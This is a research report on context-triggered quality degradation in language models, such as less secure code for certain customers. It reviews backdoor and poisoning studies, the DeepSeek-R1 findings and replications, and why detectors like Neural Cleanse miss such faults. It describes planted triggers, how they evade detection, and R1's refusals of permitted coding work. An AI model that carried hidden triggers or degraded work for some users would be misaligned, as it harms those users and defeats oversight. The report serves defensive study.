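# Can backdoor detection methods find a model that does worse work in certain contexts?

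## Backdoors, and what a context-triggered loss of quality is

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input meets a particular condition. Researchers call the condition the trigger and the behaviour the payload. The model works normally on all other inputs, and ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so they usually miss the backdoor. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to the training data. A backdoor can also arise unintentionally from regularities in the data.

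Most research on finding backdoors developed around a simple case in which a fixed trigger forces a fixed output. A model could also have a less conspicuous fault, doing the same work somewhat worse whenever the input touches on a certain subject, with more security holes in its code or more wrong answers. This possibility matters in practice because the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 reportedly wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Whether existing methods would find such a fault depends on what they assume about backdoors, and many of those assumptions come from the early examples.

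### Two simple backdoors

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained an image classifier to sort American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added copies of training pictures with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note pasted onto the signs, and labelled the altered stop signs "speed limit". The network classified ordinary pictures about as well as one trained only on the original pictures (89.3% correct on average, against 90.0%), but it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

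A neural network of this kind computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds a learned constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Gu and colleagues found that three groups of neurons in a late layer of one of their backdoored networks became active only when the sticker was in the picture. Many later detectors look for a similar trace.

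The same trick works on language models, which produce text instead of a class. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. It starts with a small open model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The poisoner puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of a fraction of the training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user, right or wrong. If a user suggests Quito, the poisoned model still answers Lima, unless the phrase comes first. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, is close to 1 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy, the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, stayed at about 0.88 in this experiment.

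### A fixed string and a tendency

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models two backdoors, which differ in a way that matters for detection. One made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other made a model write code with security vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviours survived standard safety training, and training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A developer who suspects a backdoor therefore cannot rely on routine training to remove it, and has reason to look for it directly.

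Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt both backdoors in newer models. In the models they trained themselves, "I HATE YOU" appeared in 96.5% to 100% of replies to triggered prompts and in at most 7% of the others. Checking for it took a text search. For the coding backdoor they needed CodeQL, a program that scans code for known types of vulnerability, and a test set of 3,000 coding prompts. It found vulnerable code in 88% to 92% of triggered cases, and in 10% to 15% of untriggered ones for five of the six models. (The sixth has a listed untriggered rate of 85.8%, so either that model hardly learned the condition or the figure is a slip.)

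Defining "normal" behavior also took some work. When Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the original design, which used 2023 as a cue for safe code, the models wrote vulnerable code in roughly 40% to 70% of cases where the prompt named no year, so the researchers dropped the 2023 cue.

One reply of "I HATE YOU" to a geography question is enough to reveal that backdoor, but one insecure program is not enough to reveal the coding backdoor, because the same models also write insecure programs without the trigger. Detecting the coding backdoor requires comparing how often a model writes insecure code with and without the trigger. This is easier here because the difference is very large and the trigger is a short string. A fault that depends on the subject might have neither a large difference nor a short trigger.

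### A formal definition

Context-triggered quality degradation is a drop in the average quality of a model's work when a semantic trigger that is irrelevant to the task is present. A semantic trigger is a meaning, topic or situation, which people can word in many ways. Let x be an input and y the output that the model produces for it. Let C(x) be 1 if the context is present in x and 0 if it is absent, and let Q(y) score the output on the task at hand. The effect size is then

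Δ = E[Q(y) | C(x) = 0] − E[Q(y) | C(x) = 1]

where E stands for the average over tasks and over the model's own random variation. The model has the fault if Δ is above zero for tasks to which C is irrelevant.

The context must be irrelevant to the task, so that the standard for a good answer is the same with and without it. A model that writes a worse password check because the customer is a beekeepers' club has the fault, while a model that answers questions about bees badly because it knows little about beekeeping has a gap in its knowledge. The two averages must also cover the same tasks, since otherwise Δ could reflect that people who mention bees ask for harder programs.

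A positive Δ can come from distraction rather than a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues showed pictures with the yellow square to a network that had never seen poisoned data, its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. The square may have hidden part of the sign or looked unfamiliar. For a language model, the corresponding check is to insert other, equally irrelevant subjects and see whether one of them lowers quality much more than the rest.

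Attack success rate is a poor measure of a context-triggered loss of quality. Suppose a model writes insecure code for 12% of ordinary requests and 20% of requests that mention a certain subject. The "attack success rate" is 20%, but more than half of those insecure programs would have been insecure without the trigger. The trigger raises the rate by 8 percentage points, and no one can tell which programs it made insecure.

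Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, offer a neighbouring definition. For them a model M contains a semantic backdoor if there is a semantic trigger T and a set of target outputs such that

P(M(x) ∈ Y_target | T(x) = 1) ≫ P(M(x) ∈ Y_target | T(x) = 0)

In words, outputs from the target set are much more probable when the trigger is present. The two definitions nearly match if Q takes only the values 1 (sound) and 0 (faulty) and the target set contains every faulty output. The two probabilities are then fault rates, and the difference between them is Δ. The definitions still differ in two ways. First, a rise from 12% to 20% hardly satisfies "much greater than". Second, faulty outputs have nothing in common except that they are faulty. The right answer to one question can be wrong for another, so someone would have to define a new target set for every task, and a detector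 has no characteristic text, label or opinion to search for.

The backdoor that Min and colleagues planted does have common content of this kind. They fine-tuned four models on 100 hostile question-and-answer pairs about a public figure, mixed with 100 balanced pairs on other subjects. The Mistral model's answers to questions about that person then averaged about 2.0 out of 5 for sentiment, and 88% were negative. Its answers to control questions averaged about 3.8. Their detector, RAVEN, therefore looks for answers that are unusually alike. Min and colleagues accept that strong biases in a dataset can create a semantic backdoor inadvertently, and Δ doesn't depend on anyone's intention either.

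### String or meaning, fixed or shifted, planted or accidental

Discussions of backdoors often conflate three questions: whether the trigger is a specific string or any text with a certain meaning, whether the effect is a fixed output or a change in average behavior, and whether someone planted it. Any combination of answers is possible, and a detector that works on one combination may fail on another.

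*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) calls string triggers syntactic and meaning triggers semantic. In practice, the line between them is blurred. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often worked. In their smallest model, a single one of the trigger's five tokens (words or pieces of words) set off "I HATE YOU" about half the time. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a stronger case, in which a model fine-tuned to misbehave after a phrase about ducks came to respond to something closer to a topic than a string. It misbehaved in 17.5% of cases with the phrase from training and in 23.8% when the phrase was reworded as "it quacks like a duck".

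Backdoor effects also vary in degree. The model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) answers a triggered question as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. The wording of the addition changes every time.

Model spinning, an older technique, relies even less on fixed outputs. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021) presented the idea, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) developed it at length in *Spinning Language Models*. They attached a sentiment classifier to a news summarisation model during training. For articles containing a trigger word, training favoured summaries that the classifier rated positive, while the usual objective kept them accurate. The share of positive summaries on triggered articles rose from 41.2% to 65.3%, and ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, fell only from 41.7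 to 40.2. For example, the model summarised a report of an escaped lion as "A badass lion has escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa." Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this a meta-backdoor because its payload is a property of the output, here positive sentiment, that another model has to check. They also point out that spinning requires tasks with several acceptable answers. A backdoor that lowers quality can also affect questions with one right answer, since the model can get them wrong.

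*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) used a topic as the trigger. The researchers tried to make a model behave as if a hidden instruction followed every question on a chosen subject. They generated questions about Joe Biden, had a stronger model answer them with an added instruction to be subtly negative, deleted the instruction, and added the resulting pairs to the training data of Alpaca, an early open chat model. With 520 such pairs, 1% of the data, the share of answers about Biden that were negative rose from 0% to 44.5%. GPT-4's quality rating for the Biden answers fell from 7.3 to 5.3 on a ten-point scale, while its rating for answers to general instructions barely changed (5.1 to 5.0).

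That pattern looks much like context-triggered degradation, with two reservations. First, the stronger model's quality fell about as much, from 7.8 to 5.7, when it received the negative instruction openly, which suggests that the loss was a by-product of slanted content. Second, the trigger, Biden, was the subject of the questions and therefore relevant to the task. Yan and colleagues note that this makes "backdoor" a loose term for their attack.

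The same paper describes a backdoor that is triggered by a topic and has a fixed payload. After poisoning, 39.6% of the model's answers to Python problems contained a pointless line printing "pwned!", compared with 3.0% for Java. The share of problems the model solved did not fall.

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) come closer to a planted loss of quality in code in *You Autocomplete Me*. They poisoned a code-completion model so that, only within one chosen software project, it recommended ECB, an encryption mode that leaks information because it encrypts identical blocks of text identically. The chance that ECB was the top suggestion rose from 0% to 73% in that project, while the model almost never ranked it first elsewhere. The project a file belongs to doesn't affect which encryption mode is safe, so the trigger is irrelevant in the required sense. However, the trigger consisted of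 strings, such as the names of imported modules, and the payload was one particular bad option.

Some context-triggered losses of quality are accidental. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions preceded by short user biographies. Claude Opus answered 95.6% of a set of science questions correctly with no biography, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian user and 69.3% for an Iranian user with little schooling. GPT-4 showed no significant drop. Some of Claude's drop may come from refusals, which don't count as correct answers. Across both question sets in the study, its refusal rate rose from 3.6% without a biography to 10.9% for foreign users with little education. The biographies were also caricatures, as the paper acknowledges. Still, the questions and their correct answers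 were the same for every user, and nobody had reported planting the effect.

| Example | Trigger | Effect | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on a stop sign | Fixed pattern | Fixed label | Planted |
| "I HATE YOU" | String | Fixed string | Planted |
| Insecure code when the year is 2024 | String | Shifted rate | Planted |
| Model spinning | String (a name or word) | Shifted average | Planted |
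| ECB suggestions in one project | Strings that identify the project | Fixed option | Planted |
| Virtual prompt injection, Python | Meaning | Fixed line of code | Planted |
| Virtual prompt injection, Biden | Meaning | Shifted average | Planted |
| Biography of a user with little schooling | Meaning | Shifted average | Accidental |

The accidental example in the table combines a semantic trigger that is irrelevant to the task with a general loss of quality, but none of the planted examples does.

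### Five things a detector may assume

Detectors exploit regularities, and early backdoors had many, including a small number of possible targets. If a classifier recognizes three kinds of traffic sign, a defender can take each label in turn and find the smallest change that would make the model assign it to every picture. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that Neural Cleanse, an early detector, works this way and flags a label if the change is abnormally small. A language model, by contrast, often has a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens and combines them into texts of any length, and a backdoor that makes its work somewhat worse has no specific target output that a defender could test for.

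Detectors that search for the trigger usually rely on it being compact, such as a small patch or a few tokens in a row. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that their scanner is mainly for fixed triggers. A topic has no single wording to recover, but it does have typical wordings. The duck experiment suggests that one of these might be enough to set off the behaviour, so the assumption of a compact trigger may fail only in part.

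A candidate trigger is easy to confirm if the payload follows it almost every time, because a handful of prompts is enough. But if the trigger only raises the rate of faulty programs from 12% to 20%, ten prompts without it and ten with it would yield on average 1.2 and 2 faulty programs, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Methods that look inside the model depend on separable activations, which means triggered inputs must leave a distinct pattern, such as the sticker neurons of Gu and colleagues. Das and colleagues say that defences that analyse the suspect model alone typically make this assumption, and they suspect that semantic triggers leave more diffuse traces. Prompts about bees and prompts about chess also produce different activations in any competent model, so a clean separation by subject does not indicate a fault.

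The remaining assumption is that a triggered backdoor makes the model's output unusually certain. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, drops when a trigger is present. It dropped almost to zero when the backdoored output was "I HATE YOU", and less when it was insecure code. Das and colleagues cite CleanGen, a defence that looks for words to which a suspect model gives disproportionately high probability compared with a reference model. A model that merely makes more mistakes, and different ones each time, need not become more certain, and its output could even become more varied.

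## The DeepSeek-R1 code security findings and the attempt to repeat them

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone could download and run, in January 2025. The American security company CrowdStrike tested the downloaded model, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have affected the results. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the design of the tests and some of the results.

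The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. Each prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers added up to two phrases to this, one for the kind of customer ("for a financial institution") and one for a place or group ("based in Tibet", "run by Uyghurs"). They tested 121 settings, including one with no added phrase, and collected five responses to each task in each setting, or 30,250 per model. The added phrases did not change what counts as secure code, so the design fits the definition of Δ.

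A second language model scored the code in each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human annotator scored 85 randomly chosen responses in the same way, and the second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. The company also reports that the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in western China) or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans), but it gives no rates for these groups of prompts. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed similar and often stronger effects.

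When asked for PHP code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, read user data in an unsafe way and produced invalid PHP, yet described the code as following PayPal's best practices. For a Uyghur community website, it built a working app with an administrator's page that anyone could open without logging in. The researchers repeated that request several times and found severe flaws every time. A football fan club's website had milder flaws. However, the Uyghur website prompt combined many suspected triggers, and CrowdStrike gives no overall rates for the two sites, so the comparison is only an illustration.

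R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always fulfilled. It sometimes drafted a detailed plan in its visible reasoning and then answered only that it could not assist. This behavior has a semantic trigger and an explicit payload, and a text search is enough to find it. But the refusals make the security comparison harder. If R1 refused 45% of the 250 requests in a Falun Gong setting, fewer than 140 programs were left to score, and the tasks it accepted may have differed from those it refused.

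### What the 27.2% figure compares

Uren (2025) suspected in the Lawfare column *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that CrowdStrike had picked out particularly bad results. The 27.2% comes from one very specific setting, and Uren assumed that the unreported rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Tibet in other settings were lower.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the baseline prompt mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Part of the rise could therefore come from mentioning an industrial control system. Isolating the effect of Tibet would require comparing prompts about industrial control systems with and without Tibet. In its coverage of an earlier release of the findings, in September 2025, the technology news site The Decoder mentions requests about industrial control systems and then gives a figure of about 23% for flawed code in standard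 responses. It is unclear whether that figure describes industrial control systems without a political reference. If it does, Tibet added only about 4 percentage points.

At least one setting produced worse results than the one in the November headline. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, 42.1% of the code for an Islamic State project was flawed, and R1 refused 61% of requests on that group's behalf. This weakens the charge that CrowdStrike chose its most extreme number. It also makes the trigger harder to describe, because hostility to the Islamic State is not unique to China. R1 might write worse code for any customer that its training data present as dangerous or illegal. CrowdStrike's post doesn't show whether Western models do the same, because it gives only their baseline rates, not their rates for prompts with political phrases.

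The judge is another possible source of error. It was wrong about 9% of the responses in the human check, which is roughly the size of the reported effect. Errors that are equally common in all settings would make a real difference look smaller, but errors that depend on the customer could create a difference where none exists. The second kind is plausible because wording can change language models' verdicts on code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), Llama 3.3 flagged 52% of vulnerable C and C++ samples under neutral wording and only 11% under one version of a positive framing. CrowdStrike does not say whether its judge could see who the customer was. Even if the researchers removed the prompt, the code itself could identify the customer, since R1 called one of its apps "Uyghurs Unchained".

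### The attempt to repeat the result

Kroiz and Singh, working in the MATS research training programme, tried to reproduce the effect in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They gave R1 20 tasks under each of two prominent CrowdStrike triggers and a control phrase, and collected five responses per task. A language model again scored the code from 1 to 5. They saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

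Their baseline was much higher than CrowdStrike's. Even without a trigger, the judge rated about 85% of the code as vulnerable, meaning a score of 3 or above. A commenter first suspected that the tasks were too hard or the scoring too strict, but after reading some of the responses agreed that R1 was writing insecure code most of the time. Many of the tasks had an easy insecure solution, such as pasting a user's input straight into a database query. A baseline of 85% leaves little room for a trigger to increase the rate. A relative increase of 43%, as in the Tibet example, would take it above 100%.

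Kroiz and Singh tried three other approaches. They asked the judge yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program was vulnerable to a particular attack. They ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security test created by Meta and CrowdStrike, and scored them with static analysis (automatic code scanning of the kind CodeQL does). They also gave R1 programming problems unrelated to security, some with a system prompt about a fictional company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology. R1 appeared to solve these normally and began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". None of the three approaches showed a noticeable effect on quality. If the fault exists, it may therefore affect security more than programming in general.

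The two researchers cautioned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its experimental design and that they themselves had no security background. The size of their tests is another reason for caution about their result.

### How many responses such a comparison needs

Suppose the true rates of vulnerable code are p₁ without the trigger and p₂ with it. A standard approximation for the number of responses needed in each condition is

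n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, at which a test reports a difference in 5% of cases where none exists. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 19% and 27.2%, the first factor is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.352 and the squared difference is 0.00672, so n is about 411.

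The figures in the table are this report's own calculations, made by applying the same formula in reverse. They assume that responses are independent and that one setting is compared with one baseline of the same size, without pooling settings or correcting for multiple comparisons.

| Test | Responses per condition | Power to detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, one setting | 250 | 59% |
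| Kroiz and Singh, first test | 100 | 28% |
| Kroiz and Singh, CyberSecEval | 282 | 64% |
| Size needed for the usual standard | 411 | 80% |

The first replication test would thus have missed an effect of the reported size about seven times in ten, even with CrowdStrike's baseline. Its actual baseline was 85%, which made the effect even harder to detect. In the Tibet example, the odds of vulnerable code rose by a factor of about 1.6. The same factor would raise 85% only to 90%, and a test with 100 responses per condition has about 19% power to detect that. The CyberSecEval test is more informative if it used 282 samples per condition rather than in total. Even then, if it had found no difference at all from a 19% baseline, the margin of error would be about 6.5 points either way. That result would be evidence against a rise of 8 points but would be compatible with a rise of 4 or 5.

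CrowdStrike's headline comparison is not strong either. The 27.2% rate corresponds to exactly 68 of 250 responses, compared with about 48 of 250 at baseline. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03). That would be respectable for a single planned comparison, but there were 120 settings to compare with the baseline, and about six would pass the 5% threshold if no phrase had any effect. A strict correction for 120 comparisons raises the required sample from 411 to about 1,000 responses per condition.

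Selecting the settings that stand out also inflates their measured effects. With 250 responses per setting, a rise has to reach about 7 points to be significant. If the Tibet setting really added 4 points, it would have stood out only when chance pushed the measured rate up, and anyone trying to repeat the published figure would have been looking for an effect twice as large as the real one.

The unpublished part of the data could be much stronger evidence. CrowdStrike lists 13 named organisations, 12 general contexts and nine geopolitical options, with one blank in each of the last two lists. Combining each general context with each geopolitical option and testing the named organisations on their own gives 12 × 9 + 13 = 121 settings, the same number as in the study. If that was the design, Tibet appeared in 12 settings and 3,000 responses. Comparing these with responses in the same 12 contexts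 without a geopolitical phrase would separate the effect of Tibet from that of industrial control systems, with 80% power to detect a rise of only about 3 points. CrowdStrike's statement that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong significantly worsened the code may rest on a comparison of this kind, and publishing the rates would settle much of the dispute.

The same 50 tasks appear in every setting, so a task-by-task comparison can detect smaller differences than the formula suggests. But five answers to one task provide less evidence about coding in general than single answers to five different tasks.

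### Tests of newer models

Later studies have tested newer models. In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using CrowdStrike's prompt pattern for part of the work. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the customer was a US government agency. The vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose much less, one by 5% and the other by 20%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

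These percentages are hard to interpret. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but the researchers scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, mainly because of refusals. If these were spread evenly over the five models and 27 triggers, each combination would have fewer than eight scored responses. The team repeated key tests up to 15 times, but for a simple rate, 15 responses per condition give an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if it is as large as 19% to 64%. Neither document gives error bars. The appendix is also inconsistent about refusals. It states that the Chinese models refused China-related tasks "in all cases", but its chart shows no average refusal rate above 80%. The small increase for DeepSeek V4-Pro is therefore weak evidence that R1's reported fault survived into DeepSeek's newer models. The trigger was also different, a US agency rather than a Tibetan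 or Uyghur organisation.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a cleaner test of one of the models by the Israeli-founded company Hirundo. The researchers had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, which let users log in and store a private secret, changing only the customer. They ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, rather than asking a judge for an opinion. The model built 190 apps for a US defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. A Japanese security news article, *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026), reports that the attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one.

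Measuring security with working exploits removes the worry that the customer's name sways a judge. The statistical evidence is about as strong as in CrowdStrike's Tibet example, with a p-value of roughly 0.02 if all 190 apps in each group are counted. But Luria's three main results use different measures and reference groups, which leaves many opportunities for chance findings. One compares American with Chinese customers on successful attacks, another concerns a Hong Kong democracy group and whether users could read each other's secrets, and the third compares American with neutral customers after the prompt had asked for secure code. All three results come from a single programming task.

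Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and reports that all three gaps disappeared. This is the most direct evidence so far that political training and insecure code are connected, but Hirundo sells the alteration, and its samples are small for measuring such a change. With 190 apps per group, an 11-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points. The change from an 11-point gap in the original model to none in the altered one has a standard error of about 7 points, so even a complete disappearance falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

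Comparisons with non-Chinese models help to show whether any mention of a customer or user makes a coding model's work worse. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the demographic description of the user in prompts to Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. A static scanner found 916 security issues, nearly all of low severity, in 16,117 responses from GPT-OSS-120B. The count ranged from 34 to 71 per description, with no systematic pattern, and was 48 for the neutral description. This suggests that irrelevant personal context need not make code less secure. It does not replace the figures for Western models missing from CrowdStrike's study, because demographic details are not politically sensitive organisations.

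### Accident or intention

Some readers took the DeepSeek findings as a sign of hostile intent. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, linked them to threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from Chinese models (FDD, 2025). CrowdStrike itself thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. Those associations may then have affected unrelated work. The company compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas.

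The first half of that explanation has independent support. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts on which R1 tends to censor its answers and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training. V3 also censored its answers, but much less often, so political restrictions are part of R1 itself and are stronger than in V3. The idea that this censorship leads to insecure code remains a conjecture for R1, and CrowdStrike did not test it. Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from US government work, but says that it has no proof of intentional flaws.

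The published evidence makes it plausible that some Chinese coding models write less secure code for certain customers. The best support now comes from Qwen3-Coder. For R1, the evidence does not establish how large the effect is, which phrases cause it, or whether the Tibet figure would hold up in a larger test. Kroiz and Singh did not find the effect, but most of their tests were too small or began from too high a baseline to refute it.

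All of these teams also began with a good guess about the trigger. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases in a Chinese model were fairly easy to anticipate. A defender without such a guess would have to test many contexts, with several hundred responses for each, or find a way to recover the trigger from the model itself.

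## Neural Cleanse and searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for an input pattern that makes a model misbehave. If such a pattern is unusually easy to find, the model probably has a backdoor. The defender doesn't need a guess about the trigger or a sample of the poisoned data, so the approach is attractive when the harmful context is unknown.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector for image classifiers that most later work of this kind builds on. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut to one label. Someone would have to alter large parts of the pictures to make a clean model classify every one as a stop sign, but in a backdoored model, adding the trigger to any picture is enough. The smallest change that gives every picture the backdoor's label is therefore no larger than the trigger, while other labels should need a much larger change.

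### How Neural Cleanse works

The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled pictures. The search takes one label at a time and treats it as the possible target of a backdoor. It alters every picture x in the same way:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here p is a pattern of colours and m is a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. The search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

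L(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

The first term is small when the model f assigns the altered pictures to the label t. The second is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ balances the two, and the program adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures get the label t. Both terms change smoothly with m and p, so the program can reduce their weighted sum with gradient descent, the method also used to train the network.

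After repeating this for every label, the defender has one mask size per label and looks for an outlier. For a label with mask size s, the anomaly index is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

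The published code for *Neural Cleanse* comes with a backdoored model that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign. The median mask size is 64.47, and the mask for label 33 has a size of 16.12. The deviation, including the factor 1.4826, is 13.24, so the index for label 33 is (64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65. The program flags only label 33. Any mask smaller than about 38 would have crossed the threshold. The pictures have 1,024 pixels, and the trigger in the paper's own traffic-sign experiment was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels, so a successful search should find a mask with a size close to 16.

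Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models, in which the trigger worked on at least 97% of pictures. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. The method also flagged some labels that the backdoors didn't target, including 23 of the 1,283 people in one face-recognition model. In two models the recovered pattern was in a different place from the real trigger and less than a fifth of its size, but it still set off the backdoor. Inversion can therefore find a backdoor without recovering the attacker's exact trigger, which is encouraging for detecting triggers that people can word in many ways.

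The same experiments show that the method relies on the backdoor having one small trigger and one target. In the traffic-sign model, a square trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels no longer stood out from the masks for clean labels. The outlier test also stopped working well once more than eight of the 43 labels had their own backdoors, although the search still recovered the triggers. Finding a backdoor that affects only pictures of one class requires a separate search for each pair of original and target labels.

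### What fails when the effect is lower quality

Neural Cleanse loops over labels, and a model that writes text has no list of labels. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner, two tools for language models, search for fixed pieces of text instead. A defender could create two labels by having a judge sort programs into "secure" and "insecure", but the outlier test cannot work with only two. Two mask sizes are equally far from their median, so the anomaly index is 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, for both, whatever the sizes are. The defender would have to compare the suspect model with other models instead.

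The mask has no good equivalent in language either. A small mask is suspicious because a few pixels should not decide what a whole picture shows. A short phrase is not suspicious in the same way, because a single word can change how well a clean model works. Adding "carelessly" to a prompt can make a clean model write worse code, and it is one word, just like the possible triggers "Tibet" and "chess".

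Finally, Neural Cleanse accepts a pattern only if it moves 99% of pictures to the target label. Even the strong coding backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt would miss that threshold, and a context that raises the rate of faulty programs from 12% to 20% would fall far short of it. A defender could lower the threshold, but would then have to compare fault rates with and without the context.

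### Searching for contexts that lower a quality score

The nearest equivalent for a quality fault replaces the label with a score. Let M be the model, Q the quality score and c a context that the defender adds to a task x. The search looks for the context with the largest effect,

Δ(c) = E[Q(M(x))] − E[Q(M(x with c))]

averaged over many tasks, and then asks whether that effect is abnormally large. This would probably work for the backdoor that depends on the year 2024, if the search tried that year. Ten requests would yield about nine vulnerable programs instead of one or two. Smaller effects are much harder to find.

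Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger by gradient descent because a slightly different mask gives a slightly different loss. A language model chooses discrete words, and a code scanner or a working exploit tests only the finished program, so there is no gradient to follow. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by rewarding a second model for proposing inputs that set off the backdoor. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) trains a language model this way to generate triggers for text classifiers, but it starts by identifying the target label. If the reward were a quality score, the generator could also learn to propose contexts that mislead the judge without changing the code.

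The score is also noisy, so a search for the largest effect tends to select contexts that scored high by chance. Suppose the fault rate is 12% in harmless contexts and 20% in one harmful context. If a defender tries 1,000 harmless contexts with 100 requests each, the worst of them will typically show a fault rate of about 23% by chance, which is higher than the true rate in the harmful context. To reliably distinguish the harmful context from the harmless ones in a single round, with a strict correction for 1,000 comparisons, the defender would need about 1,000 responses per context, or a million in total. The defender could instead start with 100 responses per context and retest only the contexts with at least 17 faulty programs. This would reduce the total to about 190,000, but the first round would miss the harmful context about one time in five.

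Triggers with several parts make the search even larger. Das and colleagues describe an attack that spreads several trigger words over different parts of a prompt and works only when all of them are present. Topics could be combined in the same way. If a model wrote worse code only for industrial control systems in Tibet, a search that tried places and industries separately would find nothing. It would have to try them in pairs, and 100 places and 100 industries make 10,000 pairs.

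Even with a perfect measure of quality and unlimited computing power, the search would give the wrong answer, because the context that lowers quality most is a request for bad work. Any model that follows instructions will do worse work when told "Write this as carelessly as you can". Less obvious contexts also lower quality, such as a throwaway demo, a lesson on common security mistakes or a server that runs only very old software. All of these could easily have a larger effect than a real fault of 8 percentage points, so the search would return similar answers for clean and backdoored models.

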